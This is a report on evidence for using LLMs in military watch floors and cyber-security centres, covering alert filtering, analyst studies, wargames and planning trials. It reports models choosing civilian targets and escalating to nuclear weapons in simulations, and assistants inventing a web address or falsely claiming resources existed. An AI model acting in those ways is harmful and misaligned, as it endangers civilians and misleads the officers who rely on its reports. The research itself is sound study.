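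## Alerting and monitoring: calculation and field observation

Public accounts of Maven and Agent Network give no rates for false alarms or missed events, so the best evidence on alerting comes from calculation and from cyber security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for intrusions. Some of these centres have used LLMs in live investigations since 2023, and researchers have recorded how analysts used them.

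### What a language model adds to an alerting chain

An alerting chain begins with a detector, a program that compares each incoming event with a standard and raises an alert if the event doesn't meet it. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, such as "alert if an unidentified aircraft comes within 50 kilometres". A statistical detector learns what is normal from past data. If ships in a strait travel at a mean speed $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, it might flag any ship whose speed $x$ satisfies $|x-\mu|/\sigma > 3$. Both kinds are fast, need little computing power and always produce the same result from the same input, but neither can do much with written language.

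An LLM has most to offer here. In the earlier example of contaminated fuel, a rule that searches the chat for "contaminated" would miss the message "water in bladder 3, do not issue". With an LLM, the watch officer can state a condition in plain words, such as "any message suggesting that aircraft cannot refuel here", and software sends each new message to the model with that condition. The model may recognise the message about water even though nobody listed those words. It may also falsely flag "bladder 3 tested, no water found".

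An LLM can also work on alerts that other software has raised. It can merge duplicates, so that ten reports of one explosion become one item, though a wrong merge hides a second explosion. It can rank the alerts or add context, such as the flight plan of an aircraft that set off a warning. At the end of a shift, it can draft a summary for the next watch. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of such summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real cyber incidents. Summaries that the LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while those that analysts wrote with its help took less effort and read better.

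Practitioners are wary of letting an LLM do the detection itself. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security centres in 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and about half of them could imagine an LLM that finds anomalies in raw logs and raises the alarm. Interviewees objected that a single organisation can produce millions of log entries a day, and that an LLM may treat the same event differently on different occasions. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. Both objections are reasons to leave the first detection to conventional software and use the LLM afterwards.

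### Time series and ship tracks

Researchers have nevertheless tried using LLMs to detect anomalies. *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?* (2024) describes a method in which the model forecasts the next reading in a series and software flags the actual reading if it differs greatly from the forecast. *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (2024) reports that LLMs could detect trivial anomalies but found no evidence that they could detect the subtle kind that occur in real data. The models did better when given the series as an image than as numbers, and instructions to reason explicitly did not help. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

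*AIS-LLM* (2025) presents a model that analyses ship tracks using the position reports that ships broadcast. On data from the port of Piraeus, it beat every other model in the comparison at detecting abnormal tracks, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.44. About a third of the tracks it flagged were normal, and it missed more than half of the abnormal ones. Its developers wrote their own annotations for the evaluation because no standard maritime test set existed, so the scores partly measure agreement with their idea of an unusual track. A ship that switches off its transmitter also leaves no track for the model to analyse, which would concern a naval watch.

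### What a filter gains and loses

An LLM placed behind a detector acts as a filter. Suppose that a centre receives 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are real threats. The detector catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 events. It therefore raises 9.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day on average, and the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 9{,}990 \times 0.01} = \frac{9.5}{109.4} \approx 9\%.$$

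Where harmless events outnumber threats by 999 to 1, a detector that catches every threat and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events produces about ten false alerts for every true one. An LLM that reviews the alerts and passes on 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones would reduce that ratio to about 2.2 to 1, but it would also discard 10% of the true alerts.

| Daily average | Detector alone | Detector and LLM filter |
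|---|---|---|
| True alerts shown | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| False alerts shown | 99.9 | 20.0 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 30% |
| Real threats missed | 0.5 | 1.45 |

The watch officer will notice that the list is shorter and more often right, but not that the centre now misses almost three times as many threats.

The filter may still be worth having, depending on how many alerts the staff can check properly. If they have time for 40 a day and pick them at random, they find about 3.5 threats without the filter. With it, they can check all 28 or 29 remaining alerts and find 8.55. The filter increases the number of threats found only if staff can check fewer than about 98 alerts a day; above that, it makes them miss threats they would otherwise have found. An LLM that ranks the alerts without deleting any would avoid this trade-off, because staff with time to spare could keep working down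 the list.

These figures assume that the filter loses 10% of the real threats that reach it. Its developers may instead have measured the 10% across all threats, including those the detector misses. In that case, total misses depend on whether the detector and the filter fail on the same threats. Suppose that both perform poorly on small, slow drones, and that the filter would have rejected every threat the detector misses. Half of the filter's failures would then be on threats the detector had already missed, so the filter would remove only 0.5 true alerts a day, and total misses would be 1.0 a day instead of 1.45. Shared weaknesses do less harm here than separate ones because the filter cannot lose a threat that never reaches it.

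The opposite holds if the LLM works as a second detector that reads all 10,000 events itself, so that a threat gets through only when both miss it. If their failures are independent, a threat gets through $10 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.05$ times a day, or once in 20 days. If the LLM fails on everything the detector misses, a threat gets through every other day, as often as without the LLM. A commander who wants an LLM as a safety net should therefore ask which threats each tool misses, because average miss rates don't show whether both miss the same ones. An enemy who finds one disguise that gets past both tools can also use it ten times in one night.

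The detector and the filter can also misclassify the same harmless events. A filter might discard 80% of harmless events overall but only 40% of those odd enough to trigger the detector. About 60 false alerts a day would then get through, and only 12% of the remaining alerts would be real.

### Tests of LLMs as filters

Simple LLM agents have done much worse than the 90% in this example. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of network and computer logs that contained a staged attack. Each agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for evidence, and dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. Agents organised in five common ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of those 225. The centre in the worked example would miss 4.3 of its 10 daily threats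 if it used the best of the five as its filter.

The agents' search records show how this happened. When a search returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although the agent may only have searched for the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Two designs that checked their own decisions introduced more errors than they corrected. One reviewed its decision, which corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. The other wrote itself checking questions, which corrected 25 errors but introduced 132. Both agents often reinterpreted the evidence they already had when they needed to look for more.

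Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that separates these jobs. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a decision. A second challenges that decision without sharing the first agent's reasoning. A third decides between them and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the simpler designs, but a perfect filter would have sent 18.0%, because that was the share of alerts that were real.

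This is a large improvement, but the test was easy. By the paper's count, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and those rules produced no harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line rule escalating both types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody would have known to write that rule in advance, and on another network such errors may be mostly harmless. Still, only five attack alerts tested the agents on anything else, so AIDA's score is weak evidence of how well it detects subtle attacks. The simpler agents' failures also look worse, because most of the attack alerts they missed followed a simple pattern.

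A narrower design may also help. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a study from the University of Oslo and Norway's defence research institute, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave the LLM four prepared database queries to choose from, plus a text search and one optional query of its own. A second step summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or sent the case back for one more round. The model was significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it. However, the test used one invented alert, reading "Suspicious behaviour", and two half-hour periods of logs, one with an attack and one without, so repeated runs show how consistent the system is on those two cases but not how well it would handle others.

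Some of the evidence cited to show that LLMs beat fixed rules comes from very small tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an LLM found every threat, while a set of rules found 75%. The test used six invented alerts, and the two results differed by only one alert.

### Long watches and frequent false alarms

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a dial for occasional irregular jumps, a task modelled on radar watchkeeping, and found that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Later experiments found that people respond to alarms more slowly, or stop responding, as the share of false alarms rises, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This is understandable in the worked example, where an officer who ignored every alert from the detector would be right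 91% of the time.

Air Force cyber teams face the same problem. Colonel John Picklesimer, commander of the 67th Cyberspace Wing, told a conference that small teams can easily receive more alerts than they can handle, most of them false alarms or routine attacks that automated defences have already stopped (*Air Force Eyes More Uses for AI—with Guardrails*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). His wing has worked with companies to have AI analyse the data feeds first, so that staff can "dig deep" on the significant reports. Eilertsen and colleagues write that overloaded analysts can investigate only some of their alerts, which drives staff to leave and raises the risk of overlooking a real incident.

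In the example, the filter cuts the alerts in an eight-hour shift from about 36 to between 9 and 10, or from one every 13 minutes to one every 50. Each alert is more likely to be real, so the officer has more reason to respond, although seven in ten are still false. But he now spends most of the shift waiting, in conditions closer to those of Mackworth's experiment, which may make it harder for him to stay vigilant.

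### Silent filters and stated confidence

A filter that deletes alerts without showing them makes omission errors more likely, because an officer has no reason to investigate something that never appears. Experience with the tool does not correct this. Colonel Dennis Katolin of the Marine Corps' cyber command told the same conference that people learn to trust an AI as they learn to trust a colleague, by its track record. That is sensible for advice whose results become known, but a silent filter gives the officer a record only of the alerts it passed on.

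Checking a sample of the deleted alerts would help, but slowly. In the worked example, the filter deletes about 81 alerts a day, and on average one of them is real. An officer who inspected ten of these at random each day would find a real threat about every eight or nine days, and would have a roughly one-in-five chance of finding none in a fortnight. Many people would have stopped looking by then. A security centre manager told Thurner and colleagues that because the tool works, people skip the review once, then repeatedly, until the LLM is making more of the decisions without anyone having chosen this.

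Interviewees rated over-reliance as the greatest of the five risks put to them, above hallucination. One described the change in his work as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms, because staff can discard those but cannot respond to an attack they never hear about. That is right as long as the number of false alarms stays manageable, since the overload returns if the filter lets too much through.

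One compromise is to have the model state its confidence in each verdict and pass on everything above a threshold. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of the reply, so nobody can assume that nine in ten of the alerts marked "90%" are real without checking a large number of them against what happened.

Even a score that has passed this check may not survive a move to another data stream. Suppose that the developers tested the model on a set in which half the alerts were real, and that "90%" was exactly right there. A score of 90% then multiplies the odds of a real threat by nine. In the worked example, the odds before the filter are 9.5 to 99.9, so the same score now means

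$$\frac{9 \times 9.5}{9 \times 9.5 + 99.9} \approx 46\%.$$

On raw events, where one in a thousand is a threat, it would mean less than 1%. The threshold would need resetting whenever the mix of events changed, and in a military operation the mix changes most when fighting starts.

A model can also label an ordinary event uncertain because it lacks information. Banstola and colleagues observed this in a university's security centre, where an LLM assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same type of private network connection, which looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts knew it was ordinary among students who run their own devices, but the model had no way to look this up.

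### Field observation in cyber security centres

The longest record of analysts using an LLM comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks around the clock. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common request, at 31%, was to explain or write a computer command. Another 22% of queries were about drafting or improving text, and 11% were about code. Most exchanges were short. Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

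Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. Another explanation is that GPT-4 often could not have known whether an alert was real, because it had no connection to eSentire's systems or the internet and company rules barred analysts from entering confidential data. The study also has no data on whether the answers were correct or made anyone faster. Participation was voluntary, and a minority of the analysts accounted for most of the use. There were a few signs of algorithm aversion. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped after it refused a request, though others carried on despite errors. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans a two-year follow-up that will compare the logs with analysts' own accounts.

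Analysts use much more of the model's output when it has access to the evidence and gives a verdict without being asked. Banstola and colleagues placed two researchers in the university centre as working analysts for 14 months and built an assistant that looked up each alert in the centre's own systems and drafted the report. Over the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose. They kept all or part of its text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to write their own, and they sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 alerts.

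Analysts often downgraded alerts that the assistant had called malicious or uncertain, but upgraded only two. The paper's counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but if any was wrong, accepting it was an omission error, and the study had no independent check that would have found it.

On 26 alerts, analysts also deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty. They may have had good reason, since they knew the network better. But a colleague who opens the file a month later will see a firm conclusion, with no sign that the assistant had marked it as uncertain.

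In the first four weeks, analysts used the assistant on only three alerts. They did not want to rely on its written statements of what a database had returned, even correct ones, because a model can invent such statements. The researchers then had ordinary software take a screenshot of each page the assistant consulted, and in the final four weeks analysts used the assistant on nearly half of all alerts. Screenshots let an analyst quickly confirm that a result is genuine, but they do not reveal searches that the assistant failed to make. They also did not prevent the assistant from once inventing a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked like every other item in the draft, and the analyst discovered that it was invented by asking where it had come from.

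The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. They relied on the analysts' own recollection of how long the work took by hand, and for one of the three the recorded times do not clearly show a saving. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own product, Security Copilot. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 149 novices worked 25.9% faster with it and were 7% more accurate. The trial was unblinded and has not been peer reviewed or independently replicated. Its participants were also novices, whereas the university researchers offered their assistant only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, because such analysts were less likely to miss its mistakes.

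### From cyber security to a military watch floor

The base-rate calculation for rare threats applies to any watch, and so does the problem of missing local knowledge. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that an LLM kept flagging his company's nightly backups as data theft, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks like theft. An LLM on a military watch could just as easily flag a tanker aircraft that flies the same unusual route every Tuesday. The habits of accepting a whole draft and skipping a review probably carry over to military watches too, because they depend more on workload and routine than on the subject.

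The three main users at the university took a median of 8 to 21 minutes per alert. That might suit an officer checking a logistics report, but a missile warning can leave less time than that in total. Mistakes are also easier to undo on a computer network. One analyst argued for letting software act at once because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A military headquarters cannot reverse a strike. Some of its other responses are reversible and take little effort, such as telling crews to take shelter, although crews will eventually stop complying if they get false alarms every night.

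Military staff would also find it harder than cyber security teams to learn how good their filter is. A cyber security team can replay a recorded attack and count what the tool missed. A headquarters may see few real attacks before a war and may never find out what a suspicious ship was doing. Exercises can supply known threats, but only those their designers thought of.

A company's logs usually keep arriving during an intrusion, but in war an enemy may jam a radar or destroy the post that would have reported the attack. On a military watch, an empty search may therefore be the first sign that an attack has begun, yet the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to dismiss an alert when their searches found nothing.

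## Question answering and advice: tests of the models alone

Question answering and advice are easier to test than alerting. A researcher can put the same question to a model hundreds of times and compare the answers with a key or with what experts said, without waiting for a real attack. Such tests show how a model tends to respond to a given input. No watch officer takes part, so they cannot show whether an officer would have noticed a mistake or acted on it.

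### Answers from supplied documents

A model that answers from supplied documents can fail in three ways, which a tester has to count separately. It can state something that the documents do not support. It can make a correct statement but cite the wrong source, for example by citing the maintenance database for a runway length that came from the engineers' chat. It can also answer a question that the documents do not answer, instead of writing that the information is missing.

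A single accuracy figure can hide that last failure. Suppose a headquarters tests two models on 100 questions about its own files, and the files contain the answers to only 80.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 76 | 66 |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Answerable questions: "not in the sources" | 0 | 12 |
| Unanswerable questions: invented answer | 20 | 2 |
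| Unanswerable questions: "not in the sources" | 0 | 18 |
| Share of all answers given that are false | 24% | 6% |

If the headquarters scores only the answerable questions, Model A gets 95% and Model B gets 83%. But almost a quarter of all the answers Model A gives are false. When Model B reports that the files do not hold the answer, the officer knows that he has to telephone the squadron, but Model A never reports this.

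In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) had Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it did well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats, but they reported no error rate. Caballero and Jenkins cite a study in which several LLMs summarised news articles about as well as people did, and another with favourable results on US defence procurement documents. News articles and procurement documents are finished prose, whereas chat in an operations centre is full of abbreviations, and later messages contradict earlier ones. A model that summarises news well may therefore still get the state of a runway wrong.

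Johansson and Riihonen also found that Copilot's answers changed under questioning. It first recommended LLMs for processing situation reports in real time. After further prompting, it wrote that they suit long-term analysis better than events that need immediate judgement. The second answer is probably better, but an officer who wrongly doubts a correct answer could also cause a model to change it by questioning it further.

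*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes methods for automatically checking answers against trusted documents. One method splits the answer into claims and fetches documents for each claim, one at a time, until it has enough evidence. At the damaged air base, such a check should catch the invented sentence about qualified crews, because no document mentions them. It would pass "nine aircraft are undamaged", because the 22:00 records support that. If it searches the same store in the same way as the original tool, it will also miss the engineers' message about the runway.

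A headquarters cannot safely assume that an error rate measured on another organisation's documents will apply to its own. The rate depends on how complete the files are, how well the search works and how many of the questions the files cannot answer. The headquarters therefore has to write its own test questions, including some unanswerable ones, and repeat the test whenever the model or the data store changes.

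### Battle analysis compared with officers

Advice is harder to score, because experts often disagree about the right answer. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) counted the relevant facts in each analysis. They removed the names, dates and places from ten battle scenarios published for miniature wargamers, then gave the scenarios to OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and to two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels. They gave each model six prompts, covering in order a first assessment, opening moves, a simulated staff debate, an unexpected setback and a review of its own reasoning.

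Annotators compared each analysis with about 30 facts per scenario, such as when reinforcements arrived or which objective fell. The main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of an analysis's factual claims that were right, with recall $R$, the share of the listed facts that it stated:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893. Claude scored 0.874, o3 0.865 and DeepSeek 0.806. The colonels averaged 0.879 and the second lieutenants 0.848. Claude took about 56 seconds per scenario, while the second lieutenants took about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

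The results are better evidence of the models' speed than of their good judgement. Annotators credited a fact only if the analysis stated it explicitly, which favours a model that writes at length over an officer who leaves out the obvious. Every participant also picked the right winner in all ten scenarios, so that question was too easy to show any difference between them. At least two of the battles were fictional, one between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on the North German Plain in 1977 and the other between Soviet forces and NATO-backed paratroopers in Yugoslavia in 1969. Their "facts" can only reflect what the game's designers or the researchers thought plausible.

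Each model analysed each scenario five times, but the researchers scored only the fifth run. They say in one passage that they chose it because it was the most complete and coherent, and in another that they had chosen it before the experiment. If the first explanation is right, the scores reflect the models' best work more than their typical work.

Doumanas and colleagues also compared the officers' and Claude's reasoning by hand. Officers were better at assessing terrain, such as lines of sight and chokepoints, while Claude was better at tracing legal, political and supply consequences. This suggests that a planner would do better to ask a model what the staff has overlooked than where to put the guns, although the staff would still have to turn a list of consequences into a workable course of action. The researchers add that a single, simple prompt tends to produce shallow answers. A watch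 officer in the middle of the night is likely to type one question rather than a sequence of six, and so may get a shallow answer.

### Which targets models choose

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how often models choose unlawful targets when nobody has ordered them to. In each simulation, six invented countries fight an air conflict over 14 turns, and one model plays all six. On each turn, a country chooses up to three actions from a list of 30. Five are strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, which the law of war forbids. Another five are strikes on dual-use sites, such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Those strikes can be lawful, but the attacker must weigh the likely harm to civilians.

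Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three regions.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian site at least once in a simulation. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant for the number of civilian strikes. The region had little effect on either measure. Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties expected from a strike on each civilian or dual-use target by averaging three past attacks. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to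 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are too rough to predict casualties, but the rise suggests a short test could miss behaviour that appears only later in a long exchange.

The share of simulations with a civilian strike is higher than the share of decisions that were civilian strikes, because each simulation involves up to 252 choices (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns). Making all 252 choices at random from the list of actions would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes, while Llama averaged fewer than four. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, though not reliably. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison.

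Each target in the simulation also carries an accurate label. Almost any reviewer would stop a model's proposal to "strike the civilian hospital". The harder case in an operations centre is a building that became a hospital last week but that the database still lists as a barracks. A model that never chooses a target labelled "hospital" could still propose striking that building.

### Simulated crises

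Drinkall adapted his simulation from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model at a time played eight countries in a crisis. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict. They entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the study matters mainly for the method that later researchers took from it.

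Without human players, nobody can tell whether the model or the scenario caused the escalation. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared LLMs with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the results depended partly on the model and partly on the prompt. The number of actions and their aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked for a discussion among the players or for the team's decisions directly. Describing the players' backgrounds and preferences to the models did not reproduce the differences that these make among people. An aggressiveness score therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, so an armed force that changes the prompt needs to test the model again.

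Payne (2026) used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

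Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

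No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make surrender hard for a model to choose, or that the models treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible explanation is the design of the game, since every match ended with a winner and a loser and nobody had to live with the consequences. Some of the bravado in the models' reasoning also probably came from the instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

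The finding most relevant to an operations centre is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often in games with deadlines. It used them in all eight games with a deadline and in one of the six without, counting its game against itself as two. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Even so, a headquarters might well test an advisory tool without deadlines and then use it with prompts full of times and deadlines, so it would be prudent to include deadlines in the test.

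The players had to forecast what the other side would do next, as watch officers do. Their forecasts were fairly accurate while the opponent kept to its habits but badly wrong when it broke them. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini's analysis warned that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but Gemini forecast only a nuclear threat. Staff who read that analysis could have taken the correct warning as proof that the model had weighed the danger properly, even though its forecast was wrong.

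Playing a national leader in a crisis game is very different from answering a watch officer's questions. How far a model escalates in a game, even to nuclear weapons, does not show whether it will list serviceable aircraft correctly or make up their crews. The crisis studies are more relevant to planning, when staff ask how to respond to an opponent or what the opponent will do.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. None of the studies by Doumanas and colleagues, Drinkall or Payne tested Grok, which Michael named as one of the models now in Maven. Some tendencies may outlast a particular version. Payne found that Gemini was also ruthless and OpenAI's models were also restrained in his earlier study, in which older models played a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. But GPT-5.2's restraint largely disappeared when it faced a deadline, so a model's behaviour in one test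 is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

### Different answers to the same question

Researchers usually run a model many times and report an average, but a staff under pressure may ask only once. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much a model's answer can vary from one run to the next. They gave five models a crisis over Taiwan and asked each to recommend a course of action to the US president in its own words. They ran 20 simulations per model in each of three versions of the crisis, and each simulation produced 20 answers to the same prompt.

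To compare the answers, they used BERTScore, a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning. With 20 answers there are 190 pairs, and the inconsistency score is the average dissimilarity across them:

$$I = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - B(a_i,a_j)\bigr),$$

where $B(a_i,a_j)$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed.

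All five models' answers varied far more than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. Inconsistent answers are not necessarily bad. One might recommend talks and another stronger defences, and a president could do both. But staff who receive only one of these answers do not learn that the model would also have proposed the other.

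Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next word, can reduce this variation. At zero, the model picks the most probable word every time. Shrivastava and colleagues found that, even at zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency in most of the models than random sampling had. Two officers who phrase the same question differently may therefore get different advice, and each may wrongly assume that the tool would have given the other the same answer.

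Suppose that a model recommends moving the aircraft in 80% of runs and keeping them in place in the other 20%. If the outgoing and incoming officers at a change of shift each ask once, independently, they get conflicting advice 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). If moving the aircraft is right, asking five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of good advice from 80% to 94%. But if the model gives the right answer in only 40% of runs, taking the majority of five answers lowers the chance from 40% to 32%.

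Asking a model the same question several times is most useful as a warning. If the answers conflict, the officer knows to check the sources or ask a colleague. He learns less when they agree, because a model that reads the same 22:00 maintenance records five times may list a destroyed aircraft as available every time.

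## Planning: exercises that compare machine and human planners

A plan to move aircraft off a damaged base needs more detail than advice to do so. It must specify which aircraft go where, in what order, with how much fuel and under whose protection. Since 2024, researchers and the US Air Force have compared software with people on parts of this planning work.

### How a staff develops a course of action

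*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps. The staff first analyses the mission, working out what the commander wants, what forces are available and what limits their use. It then develops several courses of action and analyses them, for example by playing each out against the enemy's likely responses. Finally, the commander chooses one.

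A course of action must be feasible, meaning the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources available; suitable, meaning it would accomplish the mission; and acceptable, meaning the likely gain justifies the expected losses and risk. The options must also differ significantly from one another, or the commander has no real choice. Software can do much of the feasibility check because fuel, distance and flying time can be calculated. Acceptability is harder to automate because someone has to judge how many crews it is worth risking for a target.

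Park and colleagues propose using an LLM to interpret the orders that start the process, and simulations to compare the options. They warn that a plan built on a wrong prediction of the enemy's actions may fail however good the rest is. Nobody has tested their architecture as a whole, and they note that public evaluations of complete systems are scarce.

### COA-GPT and a test with human users

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early LLM planner built at the US Army Research Laboratory and tested in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, received the position of every unit and a mission to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. Its instructions also included a few sentences of doctrine naming the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks. It returned a short explanation of its plan and one command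 for each of the 16 friendly units. Software drew the plan on a map, the user typed changes, and the model revised it.

The simulator then ran the battle. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4% less on average than a human expert who played the battle 15 times. It also beat earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train.

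That version received human comments that contained much of the plan. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to have only the scout hold one of the bridges and to split the other ground units into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. The higher score after these comments is better evidence that the model could follow tactical instructions than that it could devise tactics. Without comments, the text-only version still beat the earlier AI systems on average.

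COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert gave orders throughout the battle. The scoring rules were lenient about such losses. A unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and was then lost still added 10 points. The enemy also posed little challenge, because its ground units defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

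In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) built on this work and tested a similar assistant with people. One OpenAI model wrote an overall plan for protecting a sensitive site, a faster one suggested the next step whenever the situation changed, and a third answered questions. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, played the scenario with and without the assistant.

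In the busier version, with 14 threats, players investigated 84% of the threats without the assistant but only 67% with it. They resolved about 42% without it and 41% with it. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time for the map. The researchers found most of the suggestions credible, but when a player asked whether more armed units were available, the assistant wrongly said yes, when the site had only one. Getting a credible plan within seconds did not help these players, who had to read it while the situation kept changing. The players were novices, the task was simple and the assistant's answers were dense text, so trained staff with a better display might well do better.

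### The DASH trials

The best-known comparison of machine and human planners is the US Air Force's series of Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force held three in 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, each giving software teams about two weeks to build tools for one kind of decision. The Air Force wants these tools to be "microservices". *Could Microservices Help the Space Force Make Faster, Better Quality Decisions?* (Host, 2026) describes microservices as programs with specified inputs and outputs that other software can call.

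| Trial | Task | Participants | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identify which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue | Four companies, one Air Force software team, US and Canadian battle managers | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; errors on a par with people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose the best weapon system for a target | Six companies, one Air Force software team, battle management crews | Answers in under ten seconds; more than 6,000 solutions an hour from each of two vendors; accuracy on a par with people |
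| DASH 3, September 2025 | Develop full courses of action | Six companies, one Air Force software team, US, Canadian and British operators | Under a minute, with 97% viable for the best tool; about 19 minutes and 48% for people |

These results come from press releases and officers' remarks to journalists. The Air Force's research laboratory collected data on performance and workload, but the releases give only headline figures, without the number of plans scored or the scoring rules.

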